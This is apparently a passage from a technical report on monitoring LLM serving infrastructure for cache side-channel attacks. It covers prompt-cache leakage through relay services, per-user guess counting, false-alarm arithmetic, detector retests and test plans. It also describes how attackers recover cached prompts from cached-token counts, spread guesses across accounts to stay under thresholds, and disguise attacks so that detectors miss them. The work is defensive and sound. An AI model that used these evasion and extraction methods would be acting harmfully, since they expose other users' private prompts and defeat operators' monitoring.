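If several doctors ask different questions about the same patient record, their combined requests look like an attacker's guesses. Using one count for everyone led to the 93% false-alarm rate. Yan and Zhang therefore propose a separate count for each logged-in user, while still letting all users share the cached record. Anonymous visitors share a single count, so an attacker can't get a new one by opening another connection.

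Counting guesses separately for each account gives an attacker with several accounts more undelayed guesses. With the default threshold, each account gets one such guess beneath a given prefix. An attack like PromptPeek might need more than 200 accounts for an average token, but Wu and colleagues' attack on the fitness application needed only 60 requests in total, so 60 accounts would be enough. Yan and Zhang say that separate counts would still stop attacks spread over many accounts, but their rule for combining counts covers only anonymous visitors.

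An operator could make new accounts harder to obtain, or keep a second count across all users, with a much higher threshold. That threshold would have to allow for the number of people who normally use the prefix, since one suited to a single patient's record would be far too low for a popular travel assistant.

One account can also have users who don't trust each other. Sun and Xiao's examples in *Isonomy* include a thief using a stolen password or key and an AI agent following malicious instructions hidden in a document. The thief's guesses would count against the account's owner, whose answers would be delayed too.

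### When a relay merges its customers

Relays are gateway services, such as OpenRouter, that often send many customers' requests through one provider account, which makes it much harder to keep separate counts. Sun and colleagues tested five open-source relay programs and found that none gave each customer a separate provider account by default.

The researchers sent four requests to test whether two customers, Alice and Bob, shared a cache. Alice sent a long random text, Bob sent the same text, Alice repeated it, and Bob sent an unrelated text of the same kind. With OpenAI as the provider, the responses showed 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0 cached tokens, so Bob's first request had reused text that only Alice had sent before. All five programs allowed this with both OpenAI and Anthropic when the two customers shared a provider account.

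The researchers found the same problem on commercial services. On OpenRouter, they found reuse between accounts for 12 of 28 widely used models. These 12 accounted for about a third of the token volume across all the models they considered. The true number could be higher, because results for eleven other models were inconclusive and they hadn't tested four.

A provider running Mirage would see such a relay as a single user. If two of the relay's customers sent different questions after the same sensitive prefix, they would trigger the delay for everyone using the relay. The alarm would identify the relay's account but not the attacker.

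Some relays would cause the opposite problem. Three of the five programs select one of the relay's provider accounts separately for each request. If those accounts shared a cache under Mirage, one attacker's guesses would be split among several counts, each allowing an undelayed guess.

Delaying the answers also wouldn't stop the attack that recovered the eight-word secret, because it used the number of cached tokens reported in each response and didn't measure time. For the first word, the three wrong candidates each had 15 fewer cached tokens than a comparison request, and the correct one had 14 fewer. An operator who delays cache hits must therefore also report and bill them as misses. The attack used 128 requests, including checks. Another 130 requests set up the secret and repeated the test without it, to confirm that the signal came from the victim.

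The researchers recovered a secret they had planted themselves, and the short word lists made the task much easier. With 2,048 candidates for each of eight positions, the full procedure would take 98,370 requests. Two attempts with eight candidates per position stopped early because the cached prefix was missing for one of the wrong candidates. The researchers found no relay that let them reliably recover arbitrary text.

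As with CacheSolidarity and SafeKV, the relay has to pass on a trustworthy identifier for each customer. Sun and colleagues recommend computing the identifier from the customer's login with a secret key. Every program along the way has to preserve it, and the provider has to use it for every cache read and write. One relay program kept customers apart in the part that handled Grok models, but not in the part that handled OpenAI requests.

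The separation doesn't have to apply to public text. In a simulation with 5,713 requests, sharing only the public instructions at the start of each prompt increased costs by 1.7% to 2.5%. Separating everything made requests 2.29 to 3.14 times as expensive as full sharing.

For now, few relays can get this protection from their providers. None of the providers that Sun and colleagues tested let API customers supply an identifier that the provider enforces as a security boundary. Separate accounts are also limited, because OpenAI creates additional organizations only on request and Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organization. A relay could count the guesses itself, since it knows its customers. But it would miss guesses that reach the provider by other routes, and would have to estimate how long a cache miss takes without seeing how busy the provider's servers are.

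## Setting the threshold and estimating false alarms

An operator needs more than a false-positive rate to estimate how many alarms to expect in a day and how many of them will be real. Both numbers depend on how many cases the monitor checks, and the number of real alarms also depends on how common attacks are.

### How many alarms are real

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real, which is the monitor's precision:

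precision = p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the share of cases that contain an attack (the base rate), d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. The top of the fraction is the share of all cases that contain an attack and trigger an alarm, and the bottom is the share that trigger an alarm, whether or not they contain an attack.

In an invented example, a language-model service handles a million sessions a day, and 1 session in 100,000 contains an attack. Its monitor has a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On average it catches 9.9 of the day's 10 attacks, but it also raises an alarm for 1,000 harmless sessions, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. The table shows how these results change with the detection and false-positive rates.

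| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Real alarms per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.001% | 5 | 10 | 33% |

Detecting every attack barely changes the precision. The monitor in the last row misses half of all attacks, but its alarms are far more likely to be real than those of the monitor in the first row.

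*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about computer security in general. In its example, a small network produces a million log records a day, and two intrusions affect ten records each. With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 0.001%, 66% of alarms are real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share to 58%, while raising the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead reduces it to about 2%. Several of the detectors that Axelsson reviewed had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than the 0.001% needed in this example.

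Axelsson also considered studies of power stations and other industrial plants, which suggested that most operators lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. Axelsson found no similar experiments in computer security.

The least reliable part of any precision estimate is p, because an operator usually has to guess it. If attacks in the invented service were ten times rarer, the precision would fall to 0.1%, but there would still be 1,000 false alarms a day. The number of false alarms depends almost entirely on f and the amount of harmless traffic, both of which the operator can measure.

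### Rates per reading, per run and per hour

Publications use different denominators when they calculate false-positive rates. Kosasih's detector reads each program's counters every 100 milliseconds, or 864,000 times a day. At a false-positive rate of 0.01% per reading, it would raise about 86 false alarms a day for one program and about 17,000 on a computer running 200 programs. To average one false alarm a day for a single program, the rate per reading would have to be about 0.0001%.

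A false alarm rate per run produces far fewer alarms than the same rate per reading. If a program runs for a minute at a time, all day long, a rate of 0.1% per run produces between one and two false alarms a day. At ten readings per second, a rate of 0.1% per reading produces 864. FortuneTeller's rate of 0.12% per second produces about 100 a day for one server.

For some monitors, the false-alarm rate is given per hour instead. Kimpson's supply-current monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one GPU. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 GPUs would produce about 114 alarms an hour, or 2,700 a day. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, and if alarms occur independently, the 95% range for the fleet is about 70 to 15,000 a day. For GPUs that decode continuously, the upper bound is 6.3 alarms an hour per GPU, or about 150,000 a day across the fleet.

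The number of alarms can also be misleading if each one lasts a long time. When Kimpson ran harmless but undeclared calculations for 57 minutes, the monitor raised only four alarms, which together covered 99.8% of that time. An operator should therefore record both the number of alarms and the share of time they cover.

### The study of false alarms per run

*SCARF* (Wang, Sayadi and colleagues, 2020) measured how much it matters whether false alarms are counted per interval or per run. Its detector reads four of the victim program's counters every 50 microseconds, divides each run into intervals and classifies each interval separately. A single suspicious interval raises an alarm for the whole run.

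This rule makes detection easy and false alarms likely. In a run under attack, the detector has to classify only one interval correctly, but in a harmless run it has to get every interval right. If a run has n intervals and each has an independent chance s of a false positive, then

chance of a false alarm in the run = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With a rate of 1% per interval and 100 intervals, this is 63%.

The victims were RSA and AES encryption and a small test function for Spectre, none of which is an AI system. The researchers ran them on a desktop computer, both alone and with harmless programs on the other cores. Ordinary classifiers that received only the total counts for each interval were more than 80% accurate, but on average they raised a false alarm in 57% of harmless runs. Classifiers designed to compare the shapes of time series raised false alarms in more than 80% of harmless runs.

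One of the ordinary classifiers, a neural network, raised false alarms in 87% of harmless runs. When the researchers also gave it details such as the highest and lowest counts within each interval, the false alarm rate fell to 4.7%. Its accuracy was similar in both versions, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the improvement.

### A test with no false alarms

HexPADS and Kosasih's own detector each raised no false alarms in 1,000 harmless runs. This doesn't mean that their false-positive rates are zero. If the true rate is f and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n runs is

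(1 − f)ⁿ

A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 1,000 runs. The usual shortcut is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at 3/n when n runs produce no false alarms. Yan and Zhang apply it to attacks, where no successes in 500 attempts still allows a success rate of up to 0.6%.

On a server that starts 10,000 programs a day, a false alarm rate of 0.3% would mean 30 false alarms a day. A test would need about 300,000 harmless runs with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 0.001%.

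Kosasih argues that detectors should have no false positives, because even a tiny rate adds up when a detector monitors many programs for a long time. The concern is reasonable, but no finite test can prove that the rate is zero. A detector with a measured rate of 0.01% in a very large test may be better than one with no false alarms in 1,000 runs.

The runs also have to be independent. Kosasih's 1,000 harmless runs were repeats of only four programs. If a false alarm depends mainly on which program is running, the effective sample size is four. The same calculation would then give an upper limit of 53% for the share of other programs that trigger false alarms.

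### Ways to reduce false alarms

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, but the monitor will then miss weaker attacks. An operator can also take longer readings, so that the monitor makes fewer decisions, though this delays the alarm. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning Countermeasures for Detecting Microarchitectural Side-Channel Attacks*, Wang, Sayadi and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the interval from 50 to 100 microseconds improved accuracy by up to 20%, probably because longer readings contain less noise. Going beyond 100 microseconds made little difference to accuracy, but they recommend 500 microseconds because it also kept the slowdown from monitoring below 5%.

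Another method is to wait for several suspicious readings in a row. In SCARF, Wang and colleagues choose the number required, m, by using the formula

false-alarm rate per run = (n − m + 1) × sᵐ

and picking the smallest m that gives an acceptable result. With 100 intervals per run and a false-positive rate of 1% per interval, requiring two in a row gives about 1%, and requiring three gives about 0.01%. Their measurements show the price.

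| Classifier | Suspicious intervals required in a row | Attacks detected | Harmless runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree (J48) | 1 | 96.7% | 13.6% |
| Decision tree (J48) | 2 | 90% | 1.7% |
| Decision tree (J48) | 4 | 80.5% | 0% |
| Single rule (OneR) | 4 | 100% | 3.6% |
| Decision table | 2 | 100% | 0% |

The formula multiplies the rates as if every error were independent. Wang and colleagues assume that the errors are spread evenly across runs, which they consider the worst case. This is true if one suspicious interval is enough to raise an alarm, because spreading the errors affects as many runs as possible. If the detector requires several suspicious intervals in a row, errors that come in bursts are worse.

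In the invented figures below, 1% of 10,000 harmless readings are suspicious. The last column assumes that half of all suspicious readings are followed by another suspicious reading, for instance because a backup is running.

| Suspicious readings required in a row | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, errors in bursts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 50 |
| 2 | 1 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 12.5 |

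Requiring three flagged intervals in a row reduces false alarms about 10,000-fold if they are independent, but only fourfold if they come in bursts. The decision tree's errors may also have come in bursts. Its false-alarm rate was 13.6% when one flagged interval was enough to raise an alarm. From that rate, the formula for independent errors predicts at most about 0.5% when two in a row are required, however many intervals a run has. The measured rate was 1.7%, although the test may have been small enough for chance to explain the difference.

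Kimpson's readings were not independent, because neighboring ones shared four of their five seconds of data. A single disturbance could easily put three of five readings above the threshold, enough to trigger an alarm. In a separate check of 850 non-overlapping readings taken during decoding, five were above the threshold, and each was the first reading of a run. False alarms caused by the start of a run would depend on how often jobs start rather than how long they last.

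Requiring two signals to agree can work better if they fail for different reasons. If each signal independently gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases, both do so in only 0.01%. However, if each independently detects 90% of attacks, both together detect only 81%. If the false alarms share a cause, such as a rush of customers that increases both cache misses and response times, the combined false-positive rate could stay close to 1%.

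Some GPU signals are more informative together than alone. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) describes measurements on an NVIDIA L40S. Training and a Rowhammer attack both kept the GPU's processors 100% busy, but training drew 349 watts and Rowhammer drew 237. A program that imitated a cryptocurrency miner drew 87 watts, twice the idle level, while reported processor use stayed at 0%. None of these programs was a side-channel attack, so the results support combining signals but don't show which combination would detect one.

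An operator can test whether an extra signal helps by comparing monitors with and without it under the same alert budget (a fixed allowance of alarms). *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) did this for hardware failures and found that some detectors warned earlier when they used signs of trouble in the monitoring system as well as GPU readings.

Separate baselines help when normal activity varies between kinds of work. If travel customers normally try 3 continuations an hour and coding agents 40, a shared limit of 60 would avoid false alarms on the agents but let an attacker posing as a customer make 60 guesses an hour. With separate limits, the operator could set the customers' limit at 15, though an attacker who can pass as a coding agent would still get the higher limit. The operator also needs well over 10,000 readings for each kind of work to set a threshold that only 0.01% of normal readings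 exceed.

A single model can sometimes cover several baselines. Kimpson's model classified decoding, idle time and nearly all prefill as normal once its training recordings included all three, but the prefill result was measured on those same recordings.

Finally, a detector that needs little computation can screen all activity and pass suspicious cases to one that needs more. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier system in which a server looked for suspicious processor cores and started monitoring individual programs only after finding one. In one example from *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026), a system for detecting faults in computing clusters, a new job on a GPU machine raised its power from 690 watts to bursts of about 915. The first stage flagged this as unusual, but later stages classified the job as routine and its power use as physically plausible, so the system didn't raise a false alarm.

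In the hypothetical service with a million sessions a day, a first stage with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would pass about 10,000 sessions a day to the second stage. If the second stage detected 95% of the attacks it received and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless sessions, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day and detect an average of 9.4 attacks. But the harmless sessions it receives already look suspicious, so its false-positive rate on them may be much higher than on ordinary traffic. At a rate of 20%, it would raise about 2,000 false alarms a day. The second stage also cannot detect attacks that the first stage missed.

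### Choosing a threshold from the costs

An operator can compare thresholds by estimating the total cost of their errors:

cost = (missed attacks × cost of a missed attack) + (false alarms × cost of a false alarm)

The next example uses the same service, with a million sessions and 10 attacks a day. Scores average 0 for harmless sessions and 5 for attacks, and each group's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Checking a false alarm costs $10.

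| Threshold | False alarms per day | Missed attacks per day | Daily cost if a missed attack costs $1,000 | Daily cost if a missed attack costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,350 | 0.23 | $13,700 | $15,800 |
| 3.5 | 233 | 0.67 | $3,000 | $9,000 |
| 4 | 32 | 1.59 | $1,900 | $16,200 |
| 4.5 | 3 | 3.09 | $3,100 | $30,900 |

Of these thresholds, 4 is cheapest if a missed attack costs $1,000, and 3.5 is cheapest if it costs $10,000. More generally, an alarm about a session is worth raising if the probability that the session contains an attack is above

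F / (F + M)

where F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed attack. With costs of $10 and $1,000, this is about 1%. With $10 and $10,000, it is about 0.1%. A monitor whose alarms are mostly false can therefore still be worthwhile, as long as checking them is cheap and people continue to do it.

The calculation assumes that a real alarm prevents the loss and that every false alarm costs the same. The second assumption fails once there are more alarms than the staff can check, because real ones may then wait unread. If one analyst can check 50 alarms a day, the threshold in the example must be at least about 3.9, whatever a missed attack costs. A mild automatic response, such as Mirage's delay of about 60 milliseconds, can allow a lower threshold.

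Real scores rarely follow a bell curve. Occasional bursts of harmless activity can make very high scores far more common than the curve predicts, so an operator should choose the threshold from recordings. The false-positive rate may still differ from the target. Kimpson aimed for 5%, but on the test day only 0.6% of decoding readings and 0.1% of idle readings exceeded the threshold, because the idle recording used for calibration had unusually high scores.

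Different calibration recordings could also have moved the threshold considerably. Kimpson resampled the two recordings and estimated a 95% range of 0.545 to 0.641 for the threshold. Normal readings scored between 0.39 and 0.68, so the choice of threshold within the 95% range can change how many of them cause false alarms.

### Published false-positive rates

The table lists the main detectors' false-alarm rates. Detectors with the same letter were run on the same harmless activity in the same test, so their rates can be compared. A dash means a rate can't be compared with any other in the table. Group A includes a detector by Depoix and Altmeyer that Kosasih retested alongside HexPADS.

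| Detector | False-positive rate | Unit | Victim or target | Harmless activity | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HexPADS | 0% | Program run | GnuPG and a Spectre demonstration | Stress test, compiler, GnuPG, benchmark | A |
| CacheGuardian-Sentinel, reading every 100 ms | 0% | Program run | Same | Same | A |
| CacheGuardian-Sentinel, reading every 1 ms | 2.8% | Program run | Same | Same | A |
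| Depoix and Altmeyer's detector | 50% | Program run | Same | Same | A |
| FortuneTeller | 0.2% | Share of harmless activity | Arbitrary memory and planted secrets | Encryption, web server and other programs | B |
| CacheShield's method, machine-wide counts | 3% | Share of harmless activity | Same | Same | B |
| One-class support vector machine | 27.5% | Share of harmless activity | Same | Same | B |
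| SCARF's neural network, total counts only | 87% | Run of the victim | RSA, AES and a Spectre test function | Victim alone or beside benchmark programs | C |
| SCARF's neural network, more details per interval | 4.7% | Run of the victim | Same | Same | C |
| CacheShield, original tests | 0.1% to 21.4% | Run of the victim | AES, RSA and ElGamal | Database, video and memory-heavy programs | – |
| GPUGuard | 8.5% | Decision by its classifier | Programs sharing a GPU | Harmless GPU programs | – |
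| ShadowScope | 2% to 9% on average, up to 25% for one program | Program run | Image-recognition networks and standard GPU programs | The same programs without an attack | – |
| Limit below 17 interruptions (Jiang and colleagues) | More than 16% | Run of the enclave | Decision tree for handwritten digits | Compiler on the same machine | – |
| Supply-current monitor (Kimpson) | One alarm in 8.8 hours | Time on one GPU | None (detects hidden training) | Mostly idle, with 28.5 minutes of decoding | – |
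| Mirage, one count for all users | 93% | Request | Language-model service | Different questions after one sensitive prefix | – |
| Mirage, one count per user | 0% (simulation) | Request | Language-model service | Different questions after one sensitive prefix | – |

None of the processor-counter rates comes from a test with an AI system as the victim. One of the two Mirage rates comes from a running server and the other from a simulation, so they aren't strictly comparable even though they have the same unit.

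CacheSolidarity isn't in the table because Pennas and colleagues give no false-positive rate.

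## Testing a detector before relying on it

Developers often report nearly perfect results for their own detectors. *Hybrid Deep Learning Model for Multiple Cache Side Channel Attacks Detection* (2025), for example, gives a detection rate of up to 99.96%. Kosasih examined the tests in 48 papers on detectors that use processor counters, then retested the few detectors whose code still worked.

### What the published tests left out

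Kosasih checked whether each of 48 papers had properly measured its detector's accuracy and speed, how much the detector slowed other programs, and how well it worked against attackers who try to hide. None had measured all four properly.

Accuracy received the most attention, appearing in 39 papers, 32 of which reported some false positives. Slowdown appeared in 31, but only three measured it in a way Kosasih considered fair. Sixteen papers reported how long detection took, and another 15 gave only the interval between readings. Although 22 mentioned that attackers might try to avoid detection, only eight tested a modified attack.

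The tests were also hard to repeat. Kosasih found code for two detectors online and asked for the code from the other 46 papers. Of the 21 replies, 13 included code, but only two detectors worked. An operator who wants to use a published design will probably have to rebuild it from the description, and the original results may not apply to the rebuilt version.

### The retest

Kosasih compared his own CacheGuardian-Sentinel with the two working detectors, HexPADS and a neural network by Depoix and Altmeyer, on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 malicious runs. The last two columns come from a further test with 1,000 runs of each attack.

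| Detector | Harmless runs flagged | Attacks missed | Spectre demonstrations detected | Flush+Reload attacks on GnuPG detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HexPADS | 0% | 13.9% | 73% | 100% |
| Depoix and Altmeyer | 50% | 15.7% | 100% | 62% |
| CacheGuardian-Sentinel | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The first two detectors missed similar shares of attacks overall, but HexPADS missed only Spectre and the other missed only Flush+Reload, a difference that a single detection rate doesn't show. Depoix and Altmeyer's detector may have had a 50% false-positive rate because it always flagged two of the four harmless programs and never flagged the other two. In the further test, it flagged one of the four every time.

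Both published detectors also had faults that don't appear in the table. HexPADS had memory errors after a few minutes, so Kosasih restarted it for every run. Depoix and Altmeyer's detector detected only programs that were already running when it started. Either fault would make a detector useless on a server that runs all day, and could easily go unnoticed in a test of short, separate runs.

CacheGuardian-Sentinel also got its perfect score only at a 100-millisecond interval. At the shorter intervals tested, it missed more than 40% of attacks. A test result therefore applies only to the settings used in the test.

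### Disguised attacks

Kosasih also disguised the two attacks so that their activity looked like an ordinary program's. HexPADS and CacheGuardian-Sentinel, which had caught most or all of the standard versions, caught none of the disguised ones. Depoix and Altmeyer's detector flagged all the disguised attacks, but it flagged the harmless program used as the disguise just as often.

Retraining didn't solve the problem. After Kosasih added disguised attacks to CacheGuardian-Sentinel's training data, the detector caught all of them but also flagged all 1,000 harmless runs. The attacks and the harmless runs were too similar to tell apart from the readings it used.

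Disguising an attack slows it down. Recovering 436 of the 459 bits of an encryption key took about six minutes with the lightest disguise and 18 hours with the heaviest. But CacheGuardian-Sentinel missed even the attack with the lightest disguise, so an attacker would have no reason to use a heavier one. The test never reached a speed at which the detector detected the attack, so it doesn't show how much the detector can slow an attacker.

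The delay could matter more when the target is a language model. The disguised attack recovered the key by combining many partial readings, which is possible because a key stays the same. Someone reading a model's answer from the processor cache has only one chance to read each token, so an attacker who skips most readings to stay disguised should miss most of the text. No one seems to have tested this.

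Kosasih gave each detector ten seconds to identify an attack. A detector that adds up small excesses over hours would need longer, so its test should let the disguised attacks run to the end.

The follow-up by Kosasih and colleagues, *SoK*, concludes that processor counters cannot detect such attacks at all. Mandal, Kalundia and colleagues (2024) disagree in *There's Always Another Counter*. Using different counters and a language model to carry out the statistical analysis, they report detecting 100% of disguised attacks such as Spectre and Meltdown, even when the attack code ran very rarely. This is a good reason to doubt that the result for one set of counters holds for all. However, Depoix and Altmeyer's detector also caught 100% of disguised attacks, so the figure means little without the false-positive rate on the same harmless program.

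*WaitWatcher & WaitGuard* (Lamster, Rauscher and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector, WaitGuard, that does not use the counters. It runs a thread inside the protected program that waits for a change to a chosen piece of memory. On some Intel server chips, flushing that memory from the cache also ends the wait. The thread then times a read of the memory, and a slow read suggests that someone has flushed it.

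WaitGuard averages its most recent waiting times to reduce noise. When it averaged 16 waits, it detected more than 99.9% of ordinary Flush+Reload attacks but failed on a disguised version. When it averaged two, it detected more than 99.9% of both. False positives stayed below 1% even when other programs loaded the machine to 90%. Testing only the ordinary attacks would have shown no difference between the two settings.

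The victim was an AES encryption program. WaitGuard might also detect the Flush+Reload step in the attack on local models' text, but it can't detect Prime+Probe. Its detection rate also falls as one thread monitors more pieces of memory.

### Busy machines and different chips

Kotha (2026), in *Characterizing the Variance Envelope*, trained a small neural network to detect Spectre attacks on an idle Intel laptop chip, then tested it on other chips and workloads without retraining. Its F1 score was 1.00 on the same idle chip and 0.99 on a newer Intel chip. The score fell to 0.54 when memory-heavy programs ran on the original machine, and to zero against a deliberately paced attack on an ARM chip.

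With memory-heavy programs running, the detector's accuracy was 69%. If half of the test readings came from attacks, the reported figures imply that it missed about 63% of the attack readings and raised hardly any false alarms. An operator watching only the number of alarms would have thought that nothing was wrong.

The ARM result is harder to interpret because Kotha changed the chip and the attack's pacing together, and either could have caused the failure. The network also classified each reading separately, and a detector that uses the order of readings might have done better.

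Kotha's measurements also show why a threshold may not carry over to another chip. The median last-level cache miss rate for harmless programs was 69% on one Intel chip and 92% on an AMD chip. HexPADS raises an alarm only when the miss rate is above 70% and two other conditions are met. On the AMD chip, more than three-quarters of harmless readings would exceed 70%, so only the other two conditions could prevent those readings from causing false alarms.

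Fitting a detector to one kind of attack can be just as misleading. On the newer Intel chip, the median miss rate in the L1 data cache was 2.7% for Flush+Reload, 9.4% for harmless programs and 11.9% for Prime+Probe. A detector trained to flag unusually low miss rates would therefore score Prime+Probe as less suspicious than harmless programs.

Retraining can help a detector work on a different chip. In *Attack Detection with Microarchitectural Traces and Machine Learning*, da Silva Barros (2025) reports over 99% accuracy when training and testing on the same platform, and 98% across platforms after additional training.

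A detector can also perform worse in a public cloud than in a laboratory. *PROBE+DETECT+MITIGATE (PDM)* (Daneshmand, Kermabon-Bobinnec and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that cloud customers can run without access to the host's counters. It repeatedly times its own access to the victim's memory. On the researchers' own machines, it detected at least 99.72% of attacks, with a false-positive rate of at most 0.13%. On Amazon's Fargate service, the corresponding figures were 98.63% and 0.83%. These are still good results, but the upper limit on false positives is about six times as high.

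### Delay measured in secrets lost

The interval between readings is a poor predictor of how soon an alarm will come. When CacheGuardian-Sentinel read the counters every 10 milliseconds instead of every 100, its time to identify an attack fell only from 300 milliseconds to 100. When it read them every millisecond, it took longer than it had at 10.

Kosasih prefers to measure delay by how much of the attack is complete when the alarm comes, as ten of the 48 papers did. An operator can estimate this from the speed of the leak. Daneshmand and colleagues cite a rate of 41 bytes a second for a realistic Spectre attack. If a detector catches a share d of attacks after T seconds, the leak runs at r bytes a second, and an undetected attacker eventually gets the whole secret of S bytes, then

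average loss = d × r × T + (1 − d) × S

The table applies this to a 1,000-byte secret, about the size of a short system prompt. The detection rates come from different tests and cover several kinds of attack, so the results are only a rough guide.

| Detector | Time to alarm | Attacks missed | Bytes lost before an alarm | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM on Fargate | 7 ms | Up to 1.37% | 0.3 | Up to 14 bytes |
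| CacheGuardian-Sentinel, reading every 10 ms | 100 ms | 43% | 4 | 432 bytes |
| CacheGuardian-Sentinel, reading every 100 ms | 300 ms | 0% | 12 | 12 bytes |
| HexPADS | 1,100 ms | 13.9% | 45 | 178 bytes |

Reading the counters every 10 milliseconds raises the alarm 200 milliseconds sooner but makes the average loss 35 times larger, because the detector misses so many attacks. Speed matters more for short secrets. An attacker stealing 41 bytes a second would have an entire 32-byte encryption key before HexPADS raised an alarm.

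For prompt caches, it makes more sense to measure detection delay in requests than in seconds. If a monitor raises an alarm at the 60th guess, an attacker who needs PromptPeek's average of 212 guesses per token would not yet have recovered a token. OptiLeak's attacker with financial training, who needs about 19 guesses per token, would have recovered three. The attacker who knew the fitness application's template would already have all the information they wanted.

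### Slowdown under load

Kosasih measured slowdown with a file-compression benchmark in three arrangements. In the first, the benchmark used one thread and the operating system could run the detector on another core. In the second, it used enough threads to fill the processor. In the third, the benchmark and the detector had to share a core.

| Detector | One thread | Processor full | Same core |
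|---|---|---|---|
| HexPADS | None | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Depoix and Altmeyer | 3.2% | 5.5% | 41.7% |
| CacheGuardian-Sentinel | 3.4% | 17.2% | 51.7% |

A developer who tested CacheGuardian-Sentinel only in the first arrangement could honestly report a slowdown of about 3%. The 52% is close to a worst case, because the detector uses several threads and had to run them all on one core. For a busy server, the 17% is probably the best guide.

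More frequent readings tend to slow the system more. *PerSpectron* (2026) cites a slowdown of 24.88% for FortuneTeller at one reading every 10 microseconds. Daneshmand and colleagues report a slowdown of at most 2.47% for PDM on a standard set of programs.

### A test for an AI service

The retests by Kosasih, Kotha, and Lamster and colleagues did not use an AI system as the victim, so an operator will have to test the service itself separately. That test should begin with a written statement of what the attacker can observe, because a monitor that passes against one attacker may fail against another. Sun and Xiao found that published prompt-cache defenses rest on different assumptions. CacheSolidarity, for example, assumes that attackers can see whether their own requests hit or miss the cache, while PromptPeek uses the order in which answers return. Other attackers read the number of cached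 tokens in each response or time unrelated requests.

The harmless traffic should be as varied as the real traffic. For a request monitor, this means conversations, coding agents, popular templates and long documents, at quiet and busy times. For a processor or GPU monitor, it means prefill, decoding, idle periods, backups and other tenants' programs. The operator should keep whole days, users and programs out of training and save them for the test, because a random sample of readings from the training recordings would contain near copies of the training data. A detector that handles the mix poorly will usually raise most of its false alarms on one kind of work, so the operator should report a separate false-positive rate for each kind.

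About halfway through the test, the operator should install a new model or a new version of the serving software and leave the detector unchanged. If the detector fails, alarms can jump and stay high, or scores can drop and stay low. Low scores are easy to mistake for an absence of attacks, so the operator should run the same test attacks before and after the change. The operator should also record how long retraining takes. FortuneTeller took about four days to train, so on a service that updates every two weeks, a similar detector would be out of date more than a quarter of the time.

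Tests should include some kinds of attack that the developer never used to train or adjust the detector. The opposite miss rates of Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe suggest that holding back a few recordings of a familiar attack isn't enough. If the detector catches the familiar kinds and misses the new one, it has learned to recognize particular attacks and will need new examples whenever attackers change their methods. Some of the test attackers should also know the detector's rules, as in Yan and Zhang's tests of Mirage.

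The operator also has to check that each test attack leaks something. On Kotha's AMD chip, the Prime+Probe program recorded timings but recovered no information about the victim. A detector that ignored it would have been marked as missing an attack, even though nothing leaked. Published attacks don't always come with enough information to predict whether they will leak anything in the operator's test. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and Geimer, 2026) reviewed 83 papers on attacks that exploit shared hardware. Among the papers to which each question applied, 37% had not measured how noise affected the attack and 49.4% lacked usable code or instructions. The most important result to catch is a leak without an alarm, so the test should record both the attacker's success and the detector's response.

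A test attack can also be too easy to detect. Sun and Xiao note that only the first probe of a cached text is informative. A script that sends the same text 200 times therefore produces plenty of suspicious traffic but reveals almost nothing after the first request. A realistic attacker would try different texts or clear the cache between attempts.

The operator should test slow and distributed attacks at a range of speeds and with different numbers of accounts. The travel assistant's monitor raises an alarm when an account tries more than 15 endings in an hour, and finding the city and month takes at most 112 guesses. One account could make them all in about seven hours without an alarm, if the victim's request stayed in the cache. Eight accounts could do it within minutes, because each could use its 15 guesses immediately. The operator should look for the fastest combination of speed and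 number of accounts that raises no alarm, and report how much an attacker could learn that way before the cached text disappears. If customers reach the service through a gateway, the operator should also test with an attacker and a victim behind the same provider account, the arrangement that Fahey examined at OpenRouter.

Testers need to run each of these attacks many times. If a monitor catches all 20 slow attacks in a test, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, just as its false-positive rate could be as high as 0.3% after 1,000 harmless runs without an alarm.

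Finally, the operator should measure the service's speed when it is busiest, with the detector on and off. Time to first token and tokens per second are more useful measures than processor use, and the slowest few percent of answers may slow down well before the average does. The detector can also fall behind. FortuneTeller received readings twice as fast as it could process them, so after a minute it would be working on readings from 30 seconds earlier. In a long test, a detector with this problem takes longer and longer to raise an alarm, even if it still catches every attack.

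## Responding to an alarm, and when to isolate tenants instead

How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on how it responds to each one. In the hypothetical service with a million sessions a day, the monitor raised 1,000 false alarms a day. Delaying one answer by 60 milliseconds for each false alarm would add a total of one minute of waiting a day across all customers, while suspending an account for an hour each time would deprive them of 1,000 hours of service.

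### Responses in order of harm

| Response | What an honest customer loses | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | Nothing | Continue as before |
| Slow the requests | Time on large jobs | Continue at a lower rate |
| Delay the answers | A fraction of a second per answer | Look for hits in the timing of other requests |
| Stop sharing one cache entry | The time to process that text again | Probe other entries |
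| Move the workload | A pause, and a cache that has to fill again | Start again beside another victim |
| Suspend the account | The service | Open another account |

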